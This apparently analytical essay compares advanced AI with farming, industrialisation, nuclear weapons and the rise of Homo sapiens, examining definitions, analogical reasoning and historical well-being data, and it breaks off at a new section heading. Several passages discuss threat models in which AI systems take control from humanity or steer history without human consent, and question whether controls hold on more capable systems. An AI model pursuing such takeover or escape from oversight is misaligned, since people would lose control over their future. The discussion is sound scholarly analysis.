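# Comparing advanced AI with earlier turning points in human history

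## What is being compared, and in what respect

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computing techniques for making machines behave intelligently. Writers on AI's future often compare it to earlier turning points in human history, four of which recur. Our own species, *Homo sapiens*, appeared in Africa roughly 300,000 years ago and later spread across the planet. From about 12,000 years ago, people in several regions took up farming, and large settled societies began to replace small bands of hunter-gatherers. The Industrial Revolution, which ran in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, brought coal, steam and factories, and economic growth that has continued since. In 1945 the United States built and used the first nuclear weapons, each able to destroy a city.

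Some of the comparisons are sweeping. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) thinks civilisation could see changes at least as profound as those brought by farming or industry. Nobody can check either claim until someone specifies what makes one change more profound than another.

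The usual list also mixes different kinds of thing: the evolution of a species, two economic upheavals that each took generations or longer, and a weapon. AI is a technology, or a family of them, so its nearest counterpart in the Industrial Revolution would be the steam engine, which was only one part of that revolution. Scholars disagree about how much credit steam deserves, and no single technology seems to have produced a change of that size unaided. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recognize this difficulty and suggest that AI may be a method that yields a whole cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robot learning. That is plausible, but anyone who likens AI to the Industrial Revolution is still predicting that a technology will lead to change on that scale, and the prediction needs its own support.

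### Words for large changes

The phrase *existential transition* has no settled definition. Here it means a change after which humanity's survival, its control over its own affairs, or the range of futures open to it depends on new conditions. The great powers' buildup of nuclear weapons was one such change, because humanity's survival has since depended partly on a few governments choosing not to fire them. The adoption of farming was another, because a population that lives on harvests soon grows too large to go back to foraging. Under this definition, the new conditions can be better or worse than the old.

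Economists use an older and narrower term, *general-purpose technology*, for a technology that has uses across the whole economy and prompts further inventions. It starts out with much room for improvement and ends up nearly everywhere, as steam power, electricity and the computer did. Nuclear weapons do not qualify because, although they permanently changed warfare and relations between great powers, they had little effect on most of the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use that contrast to separate the *breadth* of a change, meaning how many parts of life it affects, from its *extremity*, meaning how big it is for its time. Electricity affected almost every part of life, but on their reading it did not by itself shift measures of human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did.

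They argue that all these cases are alike in that the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable and well supplied. Trying to get rid of electricity now would very likely kill huge numbers of people, because healthcare and trade would collapse.

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The wording comes from a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy at the time. Others define the term differently. In 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying how radical. In the same year, Michael Horowitz defined it by ability rather than effects, as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence (AI far more capable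 than any human). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war, "transformative" if its effects are as broad as electricity's, and "radically transformative" if they match those of farming or industry. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to their top level, so two people who agree that AI will be "transformative" may expect changes of very different sizes.

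The advantage of defining the term by effects is that AI need not resemble a human mind to count. But nobody can confirm that a system is transformative until its effects have arrived, which is why the three levels refer only to a technology's potential.

In its weak sense, *lock-in* means that a choice becomes hard to undo because so much else has come to depend on it, as with the QWERTY keyboard, which was first patented in 1878 and is still in use despite its reputation as a poor layout. In its strong sense, the one that matters for AI, it means that values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. No human regime has achieved this. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, explains how AI might. Unlike a dynasty, which has to rely on its heirs, a digital system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep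 backups in many places, and reload its original version to check that its goals had not drifted.

### Existential risk and existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these terms their usual meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorted risks by how far they reach and whether those affected can recover, and called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. Terminal outcomes need not be deadly. For one person they include a lifetime prison sentence as well as death, and for a whole people they include permanent enslavement as well as genocide. His fuller definition covers risks that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential to develop in desirable ways. An *existential catastrophe* is the event itself.

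Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which AI systems take control of the world from humanity and build a future of almost no value, but conserve *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. This is a catastrophe without extinction, because the species survives but loses its prospects. In a second scenario, humans die out after the takeover, but the beings that succeed them are just as intelligent, feel as much, and live well for as long as the universe allows. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, holds that a replacement like this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, on which good lives matter equally whoever lives them. Someone who rejects that moral premise can fairly call the second outcome a catastrophe too.

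The exact definition of an existential catastrophe remains open even among people who accept Bostrom's general idea. Extinction alone cannot be the test, because physics will eventually end all life and only an early end is a loss. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by its results, as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This definition can have odd implications. If a world dictatorship took over tomorrow, nobody could say whether it was an existential catastrophe until it had fallen or lasted. Helping a stranger across the road would count as one if it happened to lead to permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, without claiming a conclusive argument for it. On that definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that sharply lowers how good the future is likely to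 be, given the evidence.

The choice of definition matters a good deal for comparisons with the past. If an existential catastrophe is defined by its actual results, it is too early to say whether farming or the atomic bomb was one. A definition based on expected value at least allows an answer now. For most purposes, it is enough to define existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, as long as "extinction" means an early end with no worthy successors.

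A *bottleneck* is a limited period of heightened danger that a population or civilisation must get through to survive. In genetics, the word has the stricter meaning of a sharp fall in the breeding population. Anyone who calls the present century a bottleneck is claiming both that danger is high now and that it will fall for those who get through, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### Four questions

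AI can be compared with an earlier change in at least four respects: size, speed, danger, and the range of possible outcomes. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from comparing them in one respect and then drawing conclusions about another.

Size covers both how broad and how extreme a change is, and most talk of revolutions is about size. Qureshi thinks AI may differ from earlier revolutions in speed, because farming and industry took hundreds or thousands of years to remake the world and AI might take decades or less. AI fits into information technology that already exists, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find it plausible that its effects could match electricity's in a much shorter time. After earlier waves of automation, entrepreneurs found new uses for the labour that machines had freed, but a rapid change may not give them time to do so.

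Danger here means the chance of an existential catastrophe, and it can appear long after the change that causes it. The Industrial Revolution did not threaten to wipe out humanity while it was under way, but building the atomic bomb required an industrial economy. Whether industrialization counts as dangerous therefore depends on whether the comparison includes what it later made possible.

Spread is the easiest of the four to overlook, because danger seems to cover it. Imagine two changes, each with a one per cent chance of ending the species. If humanity survives the first, all its possible futures are about equally good. If it survives the second, life could turn out anywhere between drab and magnificent, depending on who holds power and what they value. The two changes are equally dangerous, but much more is at stake in how the second turns out. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence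 Explosion*, a common view among people who expect superintelligent AI is that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. This is a claim about spread, that the outcomes are very far apart with little in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls a precise version of this view Dichotomy and rejects it.

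History provides much better evidence on some of these questions than on others. Archaeologists and economists can estimate how large and how quick a past change was. Danger is harder to estimate, because each change happened only once and humanity survived. Spread is also hard to estimate, because the other futures that farming might have led to left no physical evidence.

A large change need not be fast or dangerous. Farming was about as large as a change can be, since it altered what people ate, where they lived and how many of them there were. But it took thousands of years to spread, and it posed no threat to the species, because a failed harvest in one region did not affect foragers on another continent. Nuclear weapons had narrow direct effects, but they were used in war less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and they put civilisation at risk. So showing that AI will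 change as much as farming did would not show whether it will be quick or deadly.

### AI in late 2026

Most of the comparisons concern AI that does not exist yet, but they start from systems that do. In testing before its release in November 2026, the model described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it so that a computer can check every step. AI also does part of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, speed up the company's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they now finish 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks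 without human help. Their results vary widely by task, from success at 79 per cent of checks on training runs to failure at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models' judgement is weaker. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although METR now rates the newest models' attempts as borderline, where a year earlier such attempts fell clearly short.

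## Conceptual arguments: which past events is AI like?

Anyone who expects AI to change the world as steam power did is reasoning by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of such an argument. A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. Here the source is a past event, the target is AI, and the further feature is whatever the speaker predicts, perhaps that the gains will be huge or that they will take fifty years to arrive.

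An argument from analogy never makes its conclusion certain, and sometimes it barely supports it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabited them. These similarities are real, but none of them is much evidence that a planet has life.

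### What makes a comparison a good one

Counting similarities and subtracting differences is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do. A closer match can even make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars today is more like those lakes than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But ancient Mars was more likely to support life, because cold makes life less likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for analogical inferences.

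The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The source and the target must share observable properties, those properties must have a causal link within the source to the feature at issue, and the target must not be known to lack the properties and causes that are essential to the source. Her test is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and correctly guessed from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction.

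Paul Bartha's later version has two conditions. First, in the source, a cause, a proof or a strong correlation must clearly connect the shared features to the predicted one. Second, there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. Which differences matter depends on the connection, so anyone making the argument has to state the connection first.

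Electricity took decades to raise productivity, but its wide range of uses didn't cause the delay, so AI's wide range of uses is not a reason to expect the same delay. If electricity was slow because firms had to rebuild factories around electric motors, a forecast for AI should consider how much firms must rebuild to use it. AI often reaches them through computers they already own. Even if the comparison with electricity doesn't predict how long AI will take to raise productivity, it may still give a good reason to expect most industries to use AI eventually.

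Even a good analogy often shows only that an idea is worth considering. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, which has a structure like morphine's, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did. Nobody can run a similar series of tests on the arrival of advanced AI, so people rely on the comparison itself much more than a pharmacologist would.

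### The reference class problem

A single past event doesn't give forecasters a probability, so they group the new event with similar past ones, called its *reference class*, and count how often the outcome followed. But every event belongs to many classes. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons, for example, has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that versions of this problem arise whether people define probability as a frequency, a logical relation, a physical tendency or a personal degree of belief.

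Forecasts of the danger from AI depend unusually heavily on which past events it is compared with. No general-purpose technology has wiped out humanity so far, so a forecaster who classes AI as a technology will put the danger near zero. Of the several human species alive 100,000 years ago, all but one are gone, so a forecaster who classes AI as a newly arrived intelligent species will put the danger very high. Both can reach these estimates without examining any AI systems. There are also very few past cases to use, since farming and industry are the only two economic upheavals of their scale. Narrowing the class makes the matches closer but leaves fewer of them.

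Most arguments about AI place it in one of three classes: new technologies, new modes of production, or new kinds of agent.

### A new technology or a new mode of production

The first two classes correspond to the middle and top levels of transformative AI, which differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. At the middle level, AI would be one more general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on a history that divides industrial progress into five clusters. The first was coal and steam, between 1770 and 1800. Steam-driven textile mills and railways followed, then steel, electricity, telephones and motors, then synthetic materials and electronics, and, from about 1980, computers joined to telecommunications. If AI is a sixth cluster, it should bring what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a "productivity bonus", a rise in output per worker across the whole economy.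 People would lose some jobs and find others, but they would still own and run the firms, and another cluster would eventually follow.

At the top level, AI would resemble farming or industry, which some historians call *production revolutions*. It would qualify if it sharply changed the course of the usual measures of human progress, or if it reversed a trend that people had thought permanent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot two of the measures, economic output and the capacity to make war, from 2000 BCE onwards. Both turn steeply upwards around the Industrial Revolution, even on a scale that compresses large numbers. None of the five clusters alone had a comparable effect. On this view, the pace of growth itself could change, as in the economist Robin Hanson's account of history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant pace.

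It would be circular to class AI with the production revolutions because its effects will be as large as theirs. The classification has to rest on something people can observe before the effects arrive. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest two candidates, systems that together can do most economically useful tasks and systems that automate large parts of science. Both would loosen a limit on production that earlier revolutions left in place, the supply of human thinking. This seems to me the best argument for putting AI in this class, since farming loosened the limit on food and industry loosened the limit on muscle power. But it is an argument about what limits growth, and two past cases are only weak evidence for it.

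The domestication of plants and the steam engine each led to a much wider upheaval, while nuclear weapons transformed war but did not obviously lead to anything broader. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore leave open whether radically transformative AI would follow milder versions or arrive without them.

### A new kind of agent

People run technologies and economies. The comparison with the origin of our own species drops the assumption that they would also run AI.

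When *Homo sapiens* began to spread widely beyond Africa, roughly 60,000 years ago, Neanderthals lived across Europe and western Asia, Denisovans lived further east, and a small-bodied species lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. All of them had probably disappeared by about 30,000 years ago, though many people still carry some Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA. The argument from this case to AI is that our species prevailed because it was better at learning, planning and cooperating, and that AI may become better than people at all three. Control of the future could then pass to AI systems, and human survival would depend on what they did, much as the survival of gorillas now depends on what people do.

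By Bartha's standard, the weak point in the Neanderthal analogy is the link between the Neanderthals' abilities and their extinction. Researchers still disagree about why they died out. Their brains were about as large as ours, they lived in small, scattered groups through an unstable climate, and some of them had children with modern humans. If small numbers did more harm than any lack of ability, their fate is a poor precedent for eight billion people. Gorillas are a better comparison because there is little doubt that human abilities explain our power over them.

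AI also differs greatly from both cases because companies design it to be useful, test it, and can switch it off, whereas Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*. This difference undermines the comparison only if such controls still work on systems more capable than the people using them, which is disputed. The gorilla case therefore shows that superior ability can bring control over another species, but it leaves open whether this must happen when the weaker party builds the stronger one.

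Biologists have a more general account of how new kinds of agent arise. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight *major transitions in evolution*. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined these mainly as changes in how living things store and pass on information. They also noted that things that could reproduce independently before a transition can afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole. For example, the complex cell from which animals and plants descend probably formed when a bacterium joined with another kind of microbe, an archaeon. The ancestors of both had lived on their own.

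Critics complained that the list lacked unity because its last entry, the step from primate societies to human societies with language, did not merge free-living individuals into a larger one. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* therefore separates changes in how information travels, such as language, from changes in individuality, such as the complex cell.

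AI could be like language or like a change in individuality. In the first case, people would remain individuals and gain a powerful new way to store and share knowledge, while in the second they would become parts of something else. Humans need not die out in either case. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler organisms normally live on alongside the more complex ones, as bacteria have done.

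*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that a change in individuality could happen soon. For natural selection to act on pairs of a person and an AI system, the pairs must differ from one another, produce new pairs, and pass on their characteristics. An outside structure can impose these properties on pairs that lack them at the start. In an experiment with bacteria, Rainey's colleagues put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent cells into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the rest to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, which requires an even mix, both colours survived. So selection between groups can override competition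 within them. Based on mathematical models, Rainey predicts that the partners would then evolve to depend on each other.

Rainey thinks that for humans, the outside structure could be a law. If every child had to receive an AI device carrying what the parents' devices had learned, each human–AI pair would have offspring that resembled it. Selection would favour pairs that worked well together, and after generations of this, neither partner could manage alone. One objection is that people have always handed down tools, such as hammers. Rainey accepts the similarity but replies that dependence could develop much faster with AI, because it can learn from its owner and react at once, largely by itself.

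Rainey's later article, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), describes three possible routes for AI. AI systems might persist without reproducing and only change the conditions under which people evolve. They might reproduce as lineages of their own and form partnerships with humans. Families might also hand them down. Only reproducing lineages and inherited AI could produce a new individual, and humans might not be in charge of it. When the complex cell formed, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which governs the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position despite having invented AI.

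This argument is that such a thing is possible, since it has happened among microbes and nothing in the theory rules it out for people. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue in which the 2023 paper appeared, places it in a "more speculative" line of enquiry. Selection on families would also be slow. A human generation lasts about 25 years, and AI developers replace their models far more often, so selection would hardly have started before the technology was unrecognisable. Rainey's 2026 article gives a faster example that does not depend on human generations. A company could encode its routines and accumulated knowledge in a portable AI system and copy that system to found new companies. Competition would then favour whichever systems spread best, and employers would tend to keep the staff who complied with them.

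### Blind forces and deliberate steering

*The Choice Transition*, by Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, covers a much longer stretch of history and identifies the driving force in each period by asking what a good explanation of events would mention. Ten billion years ago, that was physics, as galaxies formed and exploding stars made heavy elements. Ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago it was culture, the spread of ideas and practices between people. Each force gave rise to the next and continued to operate after the next one overtook it. Culture overtook biology partly because it can change faster.

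None of these forces produced its successor on purpose. Natural selection can produce ingenious designs, but without foresight. Individual people can plan ahead, but early culture as a whole still developed without overall direction. People copied whatever seemed to work, and made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

Modern humans have more foresight, and have eradicated smallpox and put people on the moon. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas nevertheless doubt that people in the 1870s would recognise today's world as the one they hoped to leave their great-great-grandchildren. Humans understand little about the long-run effects of their actions, mostly care more about the near future, and find it hard to act together, so much of what happens is still not what anyone chose. Old laws bind people in circumstances the drafters never foresaw, and markets respond to millions of individual wishes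 to eat meat by producing factory farms that many people find repugnant.

The *Choice Transition* would occur if someone with enough power, or a coalition, overcame all three limits. They would have to be farsighted enough to understand and shape new forces as they emerged, care a great deal about the long term, and coordinate well enough to carry out their plans. They could then decide which new forces to allow, including those that grew out of their own activities, and might keep that position forever. They would not need to control everything or be a single ruler; a democracy with well-informed voters could qualify. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think it very likely that a transition like this will eventually happen.

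AI could bring the deliberate steering of history closer. It could improve foresight and make agreement easier. For example, two rivals could let a temporary AI system see both sides' secrets and settle fair terms, then delete it. AI could also concentrate power, because rulers who no longer need workers have less reason to share power with them. Finally, AI agents could steer history themselves, with or without human consent.

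But AI might equally make steering harder. Companies can act on some scruples today and still survive because their rivals cannot expand without limit, and because people with consciences own and staff those rivals too. Competitors run by AI might face neither restraint, and then anyone who pursued a goal other than growth would be outcompeted. Since AI may also automate research, either outcome could arrive before people had time to adjust.

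The argument that deliberate steering would be permanent draws less support from history than it appears to. In the record that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe, new forces keep displacing old ones, so precedent alone suggests that steering would lose its lead too. They expect otherwise because steering would have foresight, which the earlier forces lacked. They may be right, but then the argument depends entirely on foresight, and the three earlier forces don't support it. One reader of the essay objected that a steering power would have to control all competition, along every dimension, for ever. Trial and selection may be part of learning itself, so a civilisation that still wanted to improve at anything would leave room for blind competition to return.

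Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity has almost no say over which technologies it develops, because physical constraints and economic incentives will produce roughly the same ones in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. Their evidence deserves attention even though they have a stake in the conclusion. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice.

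Inventors have sometimes arrived at the same idea at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact have also developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies much like those of Spain.

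Nuclear power and human cloning look like technologies that people chose to hold back. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job. They regard nuclear weapons as the fairer test because they have no substitute, and many countries built them. They also say that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has had the chance to refuse it.

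The examples support less than the essay concludes from them. Hall and Héroult worked from the same published chemistry, so their near-simultaneous invention shows that people who share a science invent something soon after its prerequisites exist. A list of inventions also leaves out everything that people could have made but never did. Separate societies did not always converge on the same inventions either. The Aztecs had no iron tools and used no wheeled vehicles, and Europe learned of zero from India through Arab scholars. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and a delay could matter a great deal if people used it to learn how to control AI.

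Their view also conflicts less with the Choice Transition than it seems to, since Cotton-Barratt and Douglas agree that markets and arms races shape much of the present. The two views differ mainly on whether people could ever coordinate well enough to give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Even if full automation is inevitable, that does not determine who will control the machines or for whose benefit, just as the inevitability of the telephone did not determine whether Bell or Gray would own the patent.

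### Do historical parallels console?

In October 2026 the historian Tooze, in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, objected to how people choose their parallels. When they face uncertainty, they pick a past story whose ending they know, and that ending is usually bearable, such as the defeat of fascism or the great powers' management of the nuclear arms race. Because nobody states the ending, people can take reassurance from it without having to defend it. They talk much more about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, than about Hiroshima.

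Tooze also denies that the race to build AI repeats the Manhattan Project, because money and power are arranged differently around it. A government paid for the bomb, whereas AI is funded by very rich individuals, risky debt and elaborate financial engineering. He cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the bomb would not have caused a stock market crash, but halting the AI boom now would bring down the American economy. This is a good use of the method that Bartha describes. Anyone who infers from the Manhattan Project that a government could simply stop AI assumes that the outcome depends on a political decision, and the difference in funding weakens that assumption. It has little bearing on whether AI could be as dangerous as the bomb.

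The charge that these comparisons console us is partly right. More of them involve disasters that humanity survived, such as the nuclear arms race so far, than disasters that ended everything, because nobody would be left to make comparisons after the second kind. But plenty of comparisons offer no comfort. The Neanderthals disappeared, and the mitochondria in Rainey's comparison lost most of their genes. A comforting parallel may also be correct, but the comfort is a reason to examine it more carefully.

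People who call AI unprecedented are not neutral either, because they still have to decide what to expect, and they will draw on theory, intuition or fiction. Tooze himself describes the moment as *Dr Strangelove* crossed with films about greedy financiers. Declaring that nothing in the past is relevant puts AI in a class of its own, which leaves no past cases that could prove that choice wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogy is sometimes the only available support for a hypothesis. For example, archaeologists inferred that marks on ancient Peruvian pots probably showed ownership, because living potters use similar marks that way. Some dispute that analogy is the only option in such cases, but everyone can at least see the comparison and criticise it.

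In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes using several analogies, each for a different purpose. Nuclear technology is the guide to risk because, like AI, it has civilian and military uses and could fail irreversibly. The Industrial Revolution is the guide to work and wages, where the losses may come before the gains. The history of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones is the guide to markets, where many people will use AI, few firms will build the best systems, and costs will fall. Makrehchi also notes that the nuclear comparison has limits. Bombs need rare materials and large plants, while anyone can copy a released AI model, so treaties may be too slow to control AI.

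He adds five tests for whether AI is still following familiar patterns. Is its progress still predictable from simple trends? Do people still oversee the improvement of AI systems? Do audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than new harm appears? Do computing power, energy and data still limit growth? Can schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years, or do the changes overwhelm them within months? With these tests, people can check an analogy against new evidence after adopting it, which they can rarely do with arguments about likeness alone. The results on oversight are already mixed. OpenAI's agents complete some research tasks without help, but its staff still assign them.

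Makrehchi is less careful with his general claim that disruptive changes have always become governable in the end. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. European states and markets did absorb it, but most of the native population of the Americas died, and the Aztec and Inca states ceased to exist. This example has the reassuring ending that Tooze warns about only when the history is told from the European side.

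All three of his lenses also come from things that people operate. He discusses AI systems that act on their own, but he classes them under nuclear-style risk, even though nuclear weapons do not make plans. The nuclear comparison can help explain how rival states handle a weapon that each fears the other will have. But meetings between species or between societies, such as the Aztecs and Spain, are closer precedents for whether people could keep control of something that pursues its own aims.

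## Measurements of how farming and industry changed people's lives

Anyone who says that AI will matter as much as farming or industry needs to know how much those changes mattered, and to whom. Historians have fairly good numbers for industry, but their evidence for farming comes mostly from old bones and the few hunter-gatherer societies that survived into modern times.

### Six measures over three thousand years

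In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser (2017) tried to measure how much industrialisation changed people's lives by charting human well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. He worked for Open Philanthropy but published the study as a personal project. He listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most basic to him and looked for a number to represent each over the whole period.

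He found six measures. He uses life expectancy at birth to measure health, because hunger, disease, accidents and violence all lower it. He measures economic well-being by the share of people in extreme poverty and by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of what an economy produces divided by its population. The other three measure people's power to live as they wish: the energy they use, their technology (with the capacity to make war as a proxy), and the share of them who live in a democracy.

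| Measure | Source of the figures | Before industrialisation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, world | Historians' estimates, many collected by Max Roser | 25 to 30 years | About 66 years in 2000 |
| GDP per person, world, in 1990 dollars | Bradford DeLong | 90 to 200 | 6,539 in 2000 |
| Extreme poverty, world (under $1 a day) | World Bank data, and economists' estimates back to 1820 | Nearly everyone | Falling since 1820 |
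| Energy per person per day, leading Western region | Ian Morris | 38,000 kilocalories in 1800 | 230,000 in 2000 |
| War-making capacity, leading Western region | Ian Morris | 0.5 points in 1800 | 250 points in 2000 |
| Share of people in a democracy, world | Polity IV, a database of political regimes | 0.69 per cent in 1800 | Steep rise after the early 19th century |

Average life expectancy may have changed by about five years before industrialisation, and it rose by about 36 years afterwards. GDP per person rose and fell a good deal between 1 CE and 1800, but those changes are too small to see on a chart that runs to 2000. Muehlhauser concludes that no other change in recorded history, good or bad, affected people's lives nearly as much as industrialisation.

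The size of the jump is hard to dispute, but the flat lines before it are partly his assumptions. Historians think life expectancy stayed between 25 and 30, so he drew a gently rising line through that range and did much the same for poverty. Democracy is zero before 1800 because Polity IV doesn't go back any further. He also assumes the Industrial Revolution caused the changes, which he admits is "quite plausibly wrong". Most of the curves bend between 1800 and 1880, decades after the first British factories, perhaps because industry took time to spread and to make ordinary people better off.

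Muehlhauser's starting date of 1000 BCE matters even more for comparisons with AI. Farming began thousands of years earlier, so the study can't settle whether industry changed human life more than farming did. Muehlhauser considers farming the best candidate for a change similar in size to industrialization, but sets it aside for lack of data.

He also looked for a collapse on the same scale and found none. By his estimates, the Black Death of 1345 to 1353 killed about 9.7 per cent of the world's people and Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5 per cent, and population recovered within decades. The worst loss since industrialisation came from the First World War and the 1918 flu, which together killed about 4.1 per cent. He guesses that he would start to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if a disaster killed four times that share, which he rounds to 15 per cent, or about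 1.1 billion people when he wrote. He calls the factor of four somewhat arbitrary, and adds that a worldwide dictatorship could do as much damage with far fewer deaths.

### How Morris estimates energy and military power

People need about 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay alive. Ian Morris, the historian behind two of the six measures, argues in *Prosperity in the very long run* that every kind of prosperity depends on having more energy than that. He counts food, fuel and raw materials, including animal feed. At each date he uses the most developed region in the West and the most developed in the East rather than a world average, so the Western figures come from Italy under the Roman Empire, Britain in 1800 and the United States in 2000.

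Morris starts with the year 2000, for which there are good statistics, and works back to 1700. Then he estimates two much earlier points, the ancient Mediterranean and the end of the last Ice Age, and fills in the gaps. The further back he goes, the more he has to guess. Economists' estimates of Roman output, converted into wheat, come to roughly 7,000 to 13,000 kilocalories per person per working day. Morris thinks they leave out most of the firewood, building materials, wind and water power. Economists had added at most 75 per cent to food needs to cover everything else, but he adds about 400 per cent because Roman sites are full of mass-produced pottery and metal tools, and the houses were large. This gives him 31,000 kilocalories, almost as much as north-western Europe in 1700.

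Morris combines these figures with three other measures into an index, and thinks its margin of error is probably under 10 per cent and certainly under 20. His main reason is that larger errors would lead to conclusions no historian would accept, such as that imperial Rome was nearly as developed as Japan in 1900. This check is sensible, but it relies on the general impressions that he built the index to replace.

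The industrial jump would still be large even if the Romans used twice as much energy as Morris thinks, since that would be little more than a quarter of what Americans used in 2000. Such errors matter more for the long period before industrialization. Morris estimates that energy use rose from 5,000 kilocalories in 10,000 BCE to 31,000 in Roman times, fell to 25,000 by 700 CE and reached 38,000 in 1800. This more than sevenfold increase hardly shows on a chart tall enough to include the 20th century. He therefore regards the rise since 1800 as an extreme case of growth that had gone on for thousands of years, not as a complete break with the past.

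The war-making figures are much rougher. Morris considers how many fighters a society could field, the range and force of their weapons, how fast they could move and how well the society could supply them, and he makes allowances for morale and leadership. War gamers already score these things for particular conflicts, and Morris extends the practice across five thousand years. He gives the United States 250 points in 2000 and every society before 1600 less than 0.2. He judges that Western military power grew tenfold in the 19th century, though he says the true figure could easily be twentyfold. His figure for the 20th century is fiftyfold, which he calls a "guesstimate", and he thinks a hundredfold would be just as plausible. These estimates imply that Western military power grew between 500 and 2,000 times over the two centuries.

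Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a measure of well-being because a society that can send bombs across the world in hours can also send people and goods, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin too. This reasoning holds for technology in general, but much of the increase since 1900 comes from weapons such as nuclear missiles, which made human survival less secure. On this measure, a society looks better off as it becomes more dangerous, which is a serious drawback for judging what AI might do.

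### The health of the first farmers

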